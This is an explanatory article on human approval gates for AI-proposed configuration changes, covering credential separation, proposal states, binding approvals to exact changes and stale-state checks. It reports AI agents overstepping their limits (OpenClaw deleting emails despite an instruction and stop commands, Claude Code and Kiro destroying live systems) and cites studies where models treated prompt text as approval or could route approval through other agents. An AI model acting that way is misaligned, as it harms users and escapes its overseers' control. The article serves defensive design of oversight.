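# Human approval gates for AI-proposed configuration changes

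## What an AI-proposed configuration change is

A configuration change is an edit to the settings that govern how a running system behaves, such as a firewall rule, a rate limit or a replica count (the number of copies of a program running side by side). Companies that operate networks and online services now use AI systems, mostly built on large language models, to read a faulty system's logs, diagnose the fault and draft an edit meant to fix it. The draft is a proposal until it takes effect. An approval gate is the point in the workflow that a proposal cannot pass without a recorded human decision.

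### Settings, and the damage one value can do

Engineers write programs so that part of their behaviour depends on values outside the code. An operator can then change a value without writing or releasing new software, and the change often takes effect within seconds. This is useful in an emergency, but a wrong value can also reach every machine that reads it before anyone notices. The software will usually accept a mistake such as 5,000 instead of 500, because both are valid numbers.

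A hypothetical company sells network management as a hosted service. Its 400 customers, called tenants, are organisations with their own routers and staff, and they all share the same software and servers. The company sets a rate limit for each tenant, which is the number of requests per second the service accepts before rejecting any more. The usual limit is 500. An AI model proposes raising one tenant's limit to 5,000.

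Suppose the shared servers can handle 40,000 requests a second and carry 36,000 at the busiest hour, with this tenant at its cap. If the tenant used its whole new allowance, the load would reach 40,500. Requests would wait, some would time out, and the programs that sent them would try again, adding more load. The other 399 tenants would see errors although nobody had changed their settings.

The blast radius of a bad change is the number of systems or customers it can harm. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) suggest limiting it with a condition that software can check before acting, |U(a)| ≤ β, where U(a) is the set of users that action *a* affects and β is a ceiling fixed in advance. U(a) is hard to work out. The edit appears to affect one tenant if you look at the file,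 but it may affect all 400 if you look at the servers.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of a large cloud service in which configuration bugs caused 12.5% of the high-severity incidents and code bugs caused 27%. The best figures on how far a small edit can spread come from networks. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) describes 231 broken networks, generated by injecting faults into working configurations that averaged about 16,000 lines. The faults altered 0.44% of the lines on average, but they changed 6.8% of the network behaviours under test (such as whether router A can still reach address range B), and 49.8% in the worst case. Most of these networks contained between two and eight faults, so the figures describe small edits rather than changes to single values. The benchmark also doesn't measure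 what share of small edits do harm, because it includes only faults that visibly changed how traffic flowed.

### How engineers normally change a setting

Many software teams keep configuration in text files under version control, usually with Git, a program that stores every past state of the files along with who changed what and when. An engineer who wants a new value edits a separate copy, called a branch. Git then computes the diff, a list of the lines that the edit removes and adds:

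```
  tenant: 212
- requests_per_second: 500
+ requests_per_second: 5000
```

The engineer then opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the edit into the main copy. Automated checks confirm that the file is well formed and that the values fall within permitted ranges. A colleague reads the diff and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. After approval, someone merges the edit. The hosting platform can block merges that lack approval, but only if the team has turned that rule on. Without the rule, a pull request is not an approval gate, because someone can merge the edit without approval.

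In GitOps, the main copy is the authoritative description of how the system should run. A program such as Argo CD or Flux keeps comparing the files with the running system and changes the system wherever the two differ. Engineers edit the files instead of logging in to a server to adjust a value by hand. Merging an edit is the decisive step because the program then applies it to the running system. Undoing a change takes another edit to restore the old line.

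The files and the running system can still drift apart. Bilal and colleagues write the gap as Δ = d(x_desired, x_realised), where d can be as crude as a count of broken rules. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an AI platform for Tencent's recommender systems, which decide which products a customer sees. Operators there set a weight for each item. For one item, the weight that took effect was 67 times lower than the one on the operators' screen. Anyone who reviewed a change to that weight using only the configured value would have relied on the wrong number.

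After the merge, a careful team starts the rollout by applying the change to a few machines (the canary), then watches error rates and widens the rollout step by step. If something goes wrong, the team performs a rollback, a return to the last version that worked. Bilal and colleagues explain that network devices take up a change at different moments, so a configuration that is correct once every device has it can still send traffic in loops during the rollout. Network engineers therefore check a change beforehand with tools such as Batfish, which builds a model from the candidate files and predicts where traffic would go.

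*An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) notes that network devices still frequently need a person typing at the command line. A command typed straight into a router creates no pull request, and there is often nothing to review until after it has run.

### What AI systems do in this work

The field goes by two names: NetOps, which means running communication networks, and AIOps, which means using AI in IT operations generally, from spotting anomalies to fixing faults. Bilal and colleagues sort the tools an AI system may call by their possible effect on the running system. Read tools fetch logs, measurements and current settings. Propose tools produce a report, a plan or a diff. Execute tools change the system. A model with only read and propose tools can be badly wrong without changing any live settings, until somebody acts on what it wrote.

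*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Nokia Bell Labs, draws nearly the same distinction, between writing a proposal and having the authority to commit it to the live network. Most of the systems it describes only write proposals.

Several network tools are in production. ByteDance's NetAssistant turns an engineer's question into a fixed diagnostic routine and returns the results. Alibaba's BiAn reads monitoring data and ranks the devices most likely to have caused a failure. Meta's Confucius assembles multi-step procedures from existing tools and validates a procedure before any step that could alter the network. Its developers report two years of operation and more than 60 applications. In cloud operations, Zhang and colleagues describe RCACopilot, which predicts the category of an incident's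 cause and writes an explanation for the engineers handling it.

Recommender systems, like routers, have settings that people must keep adjusting, such as weights, thresholds and feature lists. *AURA* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads records of user sessions, looks for cases where the recommender served users badly and writes changes to its code. The deployed version goes no further than opening pull requests for engineers to review. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system that chooses and runs offline experiments, while people control live A/B tests (trials of a new version on some users) and full release.

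At Tencent, the platform ran for 78 days across three lines of business. Its model diagnoses a problem and drafts an override, and the operator decides. Ao and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the decision to the operator. Some diagnoses made sense in themselves but broke business rules that the model had no access to, and some operators' decisions rested on facts that nobody had written down for the model, such as a coming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The approval step itself had been used only in an eight-day pilot of 16 runs with test users, with wider use still to come.

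### What has been tested, and how well it went

There is less published testing of systems that come closer to making changes. In a literature search that ran to 28 August 2026, Bilal and colleagues found 13 language-model systems that had been evaluated on real operational work. Eight only read and diagnosed, while five could draft changes or carry out a narrow set of actions. Four of those five had been tried only in controlled settings. No study covered the whole process from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback. The sample is small, and companies don't publish everything they run, so these findings describe only the public evidence.

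In *SoK*, a review of 139 families of papers on automated decisions in network control, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall in the evidence for claims about speed. Fifty families claimed their system was fast enough for its control loop or time budget, but only four backed the claim with a matching measurement. In one of the reviewers' own tests, decisions always met a ten-second budget when requests came one at a time, but never did when about five arrived each second and had to queue. They also point out that a well-formed answer can still exceed a shared quota. The proposed 5,000 could fail this way, with the servers running out of room even though the file was valid and the number was in range.

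The closest test of the drafting itself is the network benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues. They gave nine models the broken configurations and a list of symptoms, asked each for a repair, and used simulation to check whether the repaired network behaved as it should. The best model, GPT-5.2, fixed everything without breaking anything else in 25.5% of cases. Partial repairs were far more common, and a proposal that fixes four faults out of five may look convincing to a reader. Claude 4.5 Opus fully solved almost as many cases (24.3%) and caused less new breakage, with a regression rate of 3.5% against 8.6% for GPT-5.2. All nine models date from 2025 and could not test a repair and try again. Newer models in a better harness would probably do better, but nobody in this literature has shown by how much.

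Results on live cloud systems depend heavily on how many faults are active at once. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on failures in a running system. Depending on the agent and model, they correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems and mitigated between 40.4% and 78.5%. Tian and colleagues tested agents on a continuous stream of faults, with around sixty in an hour and about six active at any moment. A third of their score is for linking a fault to its alerts, a third for then locating the cause, and a third for repairing the fault in time. An agent that located every fault but repaired none would get 66.7 out of 100. The best of ten methods got 41.3, and timely repairs were very rare.

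That schedule is deliberately harsher than a normal working hour, and the ten methods ran on only two underlying models, so the score is a poor guide to how well the strongest systems of autumn 2026 would do. But the agents applied their repairs themselves, so waiting for a human reviewer did not cause the delay.

### One proposal, from alert to applied change

At the company with 400 tenants, an alert fires at 10:04. The service is rejecting a growing share of one tenant's requests because they exceed the limit of 500 a second.

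Before the model does anything, the software checks two settings. The first is the global switch, or kill switch, which can stop the AI function for all 400 tenants at once without a new software release. It is on, which allows the function to run. A system that fails closed would treat the switch as off if the software could not read it. The second setting is the tenant's opt-in. The function stays off for each tenant until an authorised person there turns it on, and someone at this tenant has done so.

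The model now reads the logs and finds that the tenant has opened new branch offices and sends about 700 requests a second. Without changing the running service, it drafts the diff shown earlier, from 500 to 5,000, with a short explanation and links to the supporting log entries.

The proposal joins three others in the review queue, the list of proposals waiting for a human decision, and waits behind them. The queue's rules determine who sees which proposal, in what order, and when an unanswered one expires.

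At 10:31 a reviewer opens the proposed change, reads the diff and the explanation, and approves it. Approval is the fourth control, after the switch, the opt-in and the queue, and the only one where a person judges this particular change. The system records who approved, what they approved and when.

The executor, the component that holds the credential for changing the running system, then applies the change. It applies only approved changes, and the model has no such credential. The executor writes the new limit to a few servers, monitors error rates for some minutes, and then updates the rest. It keeps the old value so that a rollback to 500 would take seconds.

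By 10:45 the alert has cleared and every graph looks healthy. The graphs would look the same if the new limit were 1,000, because the tenant is sending only 700 requests a second. Nobody can tell from the monitoring whether the limit is sensible or five times too high. The difference will show only when a faulty script at one of the branch offices starts sending as many requests as it can.

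## When AI output has no authority of its own

AI output is non-authoritative when it can affect the running system only through an authorising act that the model cannot perform. For example, the model that proposed a limit of 5,000 could not have set that limit itself, because only the executor held the credential for changing the live service.

"No path" covers every route, including unintended ones. Suppose an engineer pasted an administrator's password into a log file. A model that reads log files and can send network requests could log in and change any tenant's limit, regardless of the official workflow. The model also has a path if it can merge its own pull request, edit the executor's code or add a name to the list of reviewers.

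"Cannot" means that the system would reject the attempt, not just that the model has been instructed not to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. Anyone assessing the AI system therefore has to consider what it can cause as well as what it is permitted to do.

Either a person or a program can authorise a change. For example, a program might accept any limit below 1,000 and refuse everything else. If every proposal has to pass that program, the model's output has no authority of its own, even though nobody reads it. An approval gate is narrower because it requires a recorded human decision to authorise each change.

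It is less clear whether a second AI model can authorise a change. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry analysis which warns that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If the second model reads text written by the first, the first may be able to obtain approval by writing the right text. The second model counts as a separate authority only if such attempts reliably fail, which is hard to establish for language models.

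### Arrangements that resemble a gate

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in the model's prompt telling it to ask before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three models from different families and had each judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. Repeated runs of the same case often gave different results, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

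Jing wrote both the test cases and the alternative design that the paper recommends, so 78.1% is a poor guide to how often models ignore such an instruction in ordinary work. But the definition concerns whether the model can proceed without approval, and a much lower rate would also show that it can.

*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a proposal for structuring AI agents, argues that a language model processes everything in its context as the same kind of text. An instruction to ask for approval first appears alongside log lines and customers' form entries, and any of these can change what the model does next. The proposal therefore puts enforcement in a gate outside the model's context.

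Instructions can also get lost. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting messages until she terminated the process by hand.

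A model can even fill in "approved" itself if the structured request it sends to a tool has a field for approval status. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the host software never infer authority from text alone. At the company with 400 tenants, the executor would ignore that field and look up the reviewer's decision in a record that the model cannot write to.

A confirmation dialog is stronger than a prompt, because ordinary software waits for a person to click. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code typically run inside an engineer's session, with that engineer's credentials, and the software around the model can pause before each command. If it pauses before every command that matters, the model cannot proceed alone and the definition holds. But Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Claude Code's users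 control when it asks for permission, and that some let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. Once they do, the model can use every permission in the session.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code carry out changes from start to finish while he updated a website. Because of a small mistake in the setup of a new laptop, the automation misidentified the live system and erased it, including a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

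Another weakness of dialogs is that they usually ask about one command at a time. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show the combined effect of the steps.

Under a veto window, a change takes effect automatically unless somebody objects in time. Suppose the company used a 20-minute window and the model filed its proposal at 10:06. The new limit would have taken effect at 10:26, five minutes before the reviewer opened the proposal. The model's output has authority under this design because the model can change the configuration by submitting a proposal and waiting, and reviewers can only interrupt. This may be acceptable for changes that can do little harm. On a busy day, though, a veto window lets more changes through unread, while an approval queue gets longer.

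Reviewing changes only after they take effect also leaves the model with the authority to make them. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a software layer for authorising agents' actions, classes monitoring tools as advisory because they work after execution and cannot block anything. They are still useful when a change can be rolled back quickly and completely, as a rate limit can, but a deleted database may be impossible to restore.

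### Keeping the credential away from the model

The usual way to meet the definition is credential separation, in which the model can write proposals but only the executor can apply them. This is a form of separation of duties, an old accounting rule that no one may both request and approve a sensitive transaction.

At the hypothetical company, this requires three kinds of account. The model's account can read logs and settings and add proposals to a list, a reviewer's account can record decisions, and the executor's account can change limits. The model's account must not be able to write decisions, read the executor's password or alter the executor's code. An engineer can easily test part of this by logging in with the model's account and trying to change a limit, which the service should refuse.

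*AURA*, the Disney system that drafts changes to recommender code, works in much the same way. Its agents can read the company's analytical data but not write to it. They edit a copy of the code in a sandbox cut off from the live system, and a named engineer is responsible for every change that ships.

Separation achieves little if the executor will run whatever text it receives, because anyone who can get text to it can then use its credential. Jing's design has a channel for structured requests, each naming an operation from a fixed list with values of a set type. The list could include "set tenant 212's limit to this number" but would not include "run this script". The executor also checks that the file it is about to run is the approved one.

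Jing tested the design on 313 cases, treating the agent itself as the attacker. When the agent could execute commands directly, 98.3% of attacks succeeded. With rules for spotting dangerous actions, 30.8% succeeded. That fell to 7.7% in the full design, which differed only in that the operating system also limited what the agent's process could reach.

The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Running 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate but different results on many individual cases. The design also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The tests exposed four implementation defects that no design review had caught, which is a reason to test a separate executor rather than rely on its design.

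### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025, an AI tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reportedly deleted a live environment while working with an engineer's permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report from February 2026 that made this public. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the Kiro coding tool carry out certain changes. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the normally required approval from a second person. Employees also described another outage involving Amazon Q Developer.

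Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company wrote that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. AWS told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

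The two sides disagree mostly about blame, and much less about the facts that determine authority. If a misconfigured role was the cause, as Amazon maintains, the session had enough permission to take down the service. Kiro's output was authoritative unless its confirmation dialog was on and covered the deletion. Neither side explains whether the engineer had switched the dialog off or clicked through it.

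Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a reason to fix the role, especially when the session also includes a tool that chooses its own next step.

Afterwards AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system. The new rule fits either account, because a second reviewer is a normal remedy for human error, though The Decoder sees some tension between the rule and the claim of simple user error.

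The rule's requirements are less clear. If a colleague must approve each change, AWS has built an approval gate. But if the colleague only approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent working in that engineer's session could still delete an environment without anyone approving the deletion. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent.

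### The engineer and the outdated wiki

Amazon soon disputed another story, this time about its shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. An internal document for a review meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

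Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes an earlier wording that has "an agent" instead of "an AI tool". Amazon does not identify the incident, so it may not have been the six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout.

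The company also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the advice. It blames systems that let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have". Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a scathing commentary on both rebuttals, similarly concludes that there were too few safeguards to stop one person with bad information from causing a wide failure.

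According to Amazon, the AI tool's output had no authority of its own in this case. The tool gave advice, and a person authorized to make the change made it, but the advice still determined the outcome.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the power to make a change take effect, while effective authority is the power to determine what the change will be. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole similarly distinguished formal from real authority within organisations in 1997. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their idea to AI tools that support managers' decisions. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it even though managers still give final approval.

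In the approval at 10:31, the reviewer decided to raise the limit, but the model's proposal determined by how much. The reviewer would probably have approved 1,000 if the model had proposed it, and perhaps 3,000 as well. The model had also written the explanation and picked the log entries that supported it.

A good track record adds to this influence. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that people will naturally begin to defer to AI systems that consistently perform well, regardless of the systems' formal standing. After 200 sound proposals, a reviewer may read the next one less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

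A gate can secure formal authority, which engineers can test by trying to bypass it, but it can't secure effective authority in the same way because that depends on what the reviewer knows and does before approving. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough, since they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that reviewers need competence and time.

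Everything the reviewer saw came from the model, and none of it showed how little spare capacity the shared servers had. The approval screen could show spare capacity directly from the monitoring system. The executor could also reject any single change that more than doubles a limit. That rule would have blocked 5,000 and allowed 1,000, and it would work even if the reviewer was tired.

The model should keep some influence over the reviewer, because a proposal that could never change anyone's mind would be useless. If the model usually picks better values than the reviewer would, some deference makes the service more reliable. But the reviewer or an independent limit must be able to stop the proposals that are wrong.

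Formal authority also determines who takes the blame. *AURA* treats this as an advantage because the named engineer answers for a change that breaks the live system, and so has a reason to check it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a person may instead be held responsible for a recommendation they have no means to judge. Which of these happens depends on whether the engineer can see the evidence and has time to reject the change.

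A gate that stops only proposals from the model's account would not have caught the engineer's change in the wiki incident, because a person made it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it has such a requirement. Such a rule has to specify whether a change counts as AI-assisted when an engineer reads a model's advice and then types the command by hand, and it relies on the engineer to mention the advice. A gate on every risky change, whoever or whatever drafted it, avoids that problem, but it would still let the bad change through if the second engineer checked it against the same outdated wiki.

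## What exactly a reviewer approves

When the reviewer at the company with 400 tenants approved the new limit at 10:31, the system recorded a name, a time and what the reviewer had approved. The last item is easy to get wrong, because if the record only refers to "the model's proposal", the approval could cover a draft that the model revised while the reviewer was reading the old one. It could also let the executor apply the change a week later or twice.

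*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for making approvals enforceable, gives the example of a log entry that reads "Alice approved". An executor can't use that entry to decide whether to run the change it has just received, because the entry doesn't identify the change she approved or the rules she applied.

### The states of a proposal

A proposal is in one state at a time, and the software permits only certain moves between states.

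| State | Meaning | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The model has written the change but not submitted it | Pending |
| Pending | The change is in the review queue and nobody can alter its text | Approved, rejected, expired |
| Approved | An authorised person has accepted this exact change | Applied, failed, expired |
| Rejected | A reviewer has refused it | None |
| Expired | The deadline passed before a decision or before execution | None |
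| Applied | The executor has made the change and confirmed the new value | None |
| Failed | A final check refused the change, or something went wrong during execution | None |

A rejected proposal cannot go back to pending. Otherwise, the model could resubmit the same text until a tired reviewer accepted it. The model can still draft a similar proposal, so the software should show the reviewer the earlier rejection.

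The model must submit a new proposal to change a pending one, but a reviewer may be able to edit it directly. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a reviewer can approve, reject or edit a proposal, and an edit produces a record of the original, the edit and the result. Only the result may run, so a reviewer who changes a value from 5,000 to 1,000 has approved 1,000.

Sometimes the reviewer lacks a fact needed to decide. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) distinguishes holding a proposal from rejecting it. A held proposal can continue unchanged once the missing fact arrives, so it stays pending in the table above. A rejection means reliable facts have confirmed a violation, and unrelated new evidence cannot reverse it.

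"Failed" is the hardest state to define, because some or all of the change may still have taken effect. The executor may have updated three servers and then stopped, or it may have sent the command and lost the connection before the reply, so the limit could be the old value or the new one. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system, EffectMatch, that records such an outcome as indeterminate and blocks any later step that depends on it.

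In *Guarded Commits*, the executor may retry a failed call with an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat, while EffectMatch treats the approval as used up and requires new authority for another attempt. A retry can do harm even if it only sets the same value again. For example, if the first attempt set a limit to 1,000 and an engineer then lowered it, the second attempt would undo the engineer's change. Requiring a new approval is safer when nobody knows how the first attempt ended.

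### What the request must show

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a software vendor's guide to building approval steps in its own product, warns that an approve button without evidence "only asks a person to accept the automation's confidence". A reviewer needs six things. For the proposal to raise tenant 212's limit, they would look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
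|---|---|
| Target | The rate limit of tenant 212 on the live service |
| Current value | 500, read from the running service at 10:06 |
| New value | 5,000 |
| Evidence | The tenant sends about 700 requests a second, and log entries show new branch offices |
| Expected effect | Rejections stop. The tenant could add up to 4,500 requests a second at the busiest hour, when the servers have room for 4,000 |
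| Way back | Restore the limit of 500, which takes seconds |

The fifth row adds the spare capacity, read from the monitoring system, that the reviewer lacked at 10:31.

The current value has to come from the live system too. CloudFormation, an AWS service that sets up cloud resources from a template, normally previews a change by comparing the new template with the old one. In AWS's demonstration, somebody raises a program's memory to 512 MB by hand during an outage, while the new template specifies 256 MB. The ordinary preview ignores the manual change, so a reviewer would not see that the deployment will halve the memory. In November 2025, AWS introduced a preview that compares the new template, the last deployed template and the live state (AWS, 2025).

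If a deployment fails, that feature also lets CloudFormation restore the actual state from before the deployment, in this case 512 MB. Reverting to the previous template would be a poor rollback plan, because that template may not describe what was running. A request for a change that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, should be clearly labeled as such.

Elastic's guide also includes what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. According to the guide, having to type in a server name or a value is a warning sign that the model's proposal was not specific enough.

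### Tying the decision to the change

Suppose the reviewer sees the capacity figure and rejects a limit of 5,000. The model submits a new proposal to raise the limit from 500 to 1,000, and the reviewer approves it at 10:40. Five steps link the approval to this specific change.

The software first computes a hash of the proposal, a short code derived from the exact text. Changing one digit produces a different code, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. The hash should cover the target, the old value and the new value. EffectMatch puts the change into a standard form before hashing so that differences in layout don't affect the code. It also builds the reviewer's screen from the same content that it binds to the approval. Otherwise, the reviewer could read one change and approve another.

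Next, the software stores the hash with the reviewer's identity, the time and the version of the approval policy (the company's rules about who may approve what). The identity should come from the login. In one of Elastic's sample notifications, the words after "Approved by" come from the reviewer's free-text notes, so the message could show the wrong name or no name.

The policy version matters because rules change. *Guarded Commits* fixes the version when the transaction begins and evaluates the approval against it, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision later. But if the company tightens its rules at 10:45 because of an incident, it has to decide whether an approval from 10:40 still counts. The cautious choice is to cancel that approval.

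The third step is to set an expiry time for the request. The waiting step in Elastic's product has no default timeout, so a request stays open indefinitely unless the workflow's author sets a limit. The guide's example allows 30 minutes for the whole run. The guide suggests a few minutes for shifting traffic during an outage and some hours for planned maintenance. An approved change also needs a deadline, because the executor may be busy or offline when the approval arrives.

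Just before applying a change, the executor recomputes its hash and compares it with the record, then checks the expiry time and the live state. It then marks the approval as used before making the change. If the executor crashes after that, the approval stays used and somebody has to submit a new request. This is inconvenient, but it prevents one approval from producing two changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch by removing one check at a time and introducing a fault that the missing check should have caught. Without the one-use rule, a repeated request took effect a second time in all 20 runs. In another test, the system checked a version that marked an invoice as paid, then somebody swapped in a version that marked it as cancelled. Without the link between the permit and the checked version, the wrong version went through in all 20 runs. The complete system stopped all of these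 attempts. The team chose faults to suit each check, so the results show that the checks aren't redundant, but not how often such faults occur in practice.

Many real gates implement only some of the steps. Anthropic publishes a sample script for companies that let Claude Code release software. The script allows a production release only if it finds an approved change ticket for that exact version, and it blocks the release if the lookup fails. Anthropic notes that the gate works only if the agent cannot write to the tickets. An engineer who alters the session's environment can also change the script's result, and a server labelled "dev" could point to production, so Anthropic's guide recommends that the production server check the ticket too.

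The script itself does not check an expiry time or mark the ticket as used. If engineers roll back a faulty release, the agent could use the same ticket to release that version again, unless the ticket system had closed the ticket.

### When the live value changes after approval

At 10:40 the reviewer approves raising the tenant's limit from 500 to 1,000, but another rollout keeps the executor busy until 10:55. At 10:47 an engineer notices that a faulty script at one of the tenant's branch offices is flooding the service, so she cuts the limit to 200 by hand.

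At 10:55, an executor that checks only the approval would find no problem, because the hash matches and the approval is 15 minutes old and unused. It would undo the emergency fix by raising the limit from 200 to 1,000, a fivefold increase during an incident that nobody had agreed to. The reviewer had agreed only to double a limit of 500 under normal conditions.

If the executor reads the live value first, it finds 200 where the approval specifies 500, so it refuses to apply the change and the proposal moves to failed. The model can draft a new proposal from the current facts, and the next reviewer will see the engineer's change. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that control devices, states the general rule that authorisation is relative to the captured state, so a later change requires a new check or protection in the device's own service.

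A check can also become outdated before software acts on it, which led to an AWS outage in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in place. One copy ran unusually slowly, and another finished applying a newer plan in the meantime. The slow copy then overwrote the service's main address with its old plan. A clean-up process deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.

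Customers could not open new connections to DynamoDB there for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. The outage involved no AI system or human approval, but an executor that checks the live value at 10:55 and writes at 10:57 has the same weakness. The remedy is to combine the check and the write into a single operation that nothing can interrupt, such as "set the limit to 1,000 only if it is still 500". In databases, EffectMatch similarly locks the relevant tables before it reads them and holds the lock until it has saved or undone the change.

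Checking the old value will not catch every outdated approval. Suppose nobody changes tenant 212's limit, but by 10:55 other tenants have grown and the servers have room for only 200 more requests a second. The live value is still 500, but raising it by 500 is no longer justified. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an approved invoice payment to a vendor that the company blocklists before the payment goes out. The approval should no longer count, even though the invoice hasn't changed.

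A company can list the few facts that the decision depended on, here the old limit and the spare capacity, and recheck those. This is more practical than cancelling the approval whenever anything in the system changes, because on a busy network almost no approval would then last long enough to use. Somebody has to choose the list, and any fact left off it will go unchecked.

### From the approved text to the actual edit

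The executor can also apply an approved diff to the wrong line. A diff usually locates its edit by line numbers and a few surrounding lines. In a file with 400 tenants, most with a limit of 500, many passages look nearly the same. A tool that tolerates small mismatches may raise the limit of tenant 213 when the reviewer approved a change for tenant 212. A hash of the diff would not reveal this, because the diff is the same one the reviewer saw.

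In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) measured this kind of error on settings files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each of the 83 tasks specified one correct change to one value. In the three main methods, the model rewrote the entire file, wrote a diff, or gave only a field's name and new value to ordinary code that made the edit. Each of two models attempted every task five times with each method, for 415 runs per model per method.

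| Method | Correct with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| Model writes a diff, strict matching | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Same, with up to two retries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Code applies a structured field change | 100% | 100% |

The weaker model usually reformatted the file when it rewrote it, so changing one value produced a diff averaging 921 lines. No one could expect a reviewer to find an unwanted edit in a diff that long. The stronger model was usually right, but on six tasks it succeeded in some runs and damaged the file in others.

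The low scores for diffs came mostly from wrong line numbers, which a strict tool rejects. On its tolerant setting, the widely used tool GNU patch applied 96.4% of Claude's diffs. But 14.0% of all the diffs produced a wrong edit with no error message, and that share rose to 20.2% when the tool also ignored differences in spacing. Another program, which ignored line numbers but required a unique match, applied 67.5% correctly and rejected the rest. For an approval gate, rejections are much less harmful than silent wrong edits because somebody will notice them.

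The perfect score for structured changes is less impressive than it looks, because the test gave the editing code the correct field and value and so did not measure how often a model would name the wrong field. The code also had a known gap in how it handled YAML, the file format. When a line referred to a value defined elsewhere, the code edited the shared definition when it should have refused the change.

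The study is a single-author preprint, and its author also built the tool that uses the structured method. About 80 of the 83 tasks edit the same file, so the exact rates may differ for other files. The misplaced edits are still a good reason to apply a diff to a copy first, show the reviewer the resulting change, and hash the result along with the diff.

### Effects that the request leaves out

A change can apply to the right target and still do more than the request describes. Suppose an old script doubles a tenant's storage quota whenever its rate limit rises. The request includes only the rate limit, so the reviewer cannot approve or reject the larger quota.

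Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical beforehand, but one case in each pair would produce an unapproved extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging only the requests, let 8 of the harmless cases through and withheld the other 30. Because the requests in each pair were the same, it also let 8 harmful cases through. Even a careful human reviewer with the same information would face the same trade-off between withholding harmless cases and letting harmful ones through.

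EffectMatch therefore compares the approved change with what actually happens. Where the database allows it, the system makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and saves the result only if the list matches the approval. In 12 business tasks with faults added, it rejected all 117 incorrect results, while a simpler system that stopped only when a tool reported an error accepted all of them. In a separate timing test, the comparison added about a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a 25-minute wait for a reviewer.

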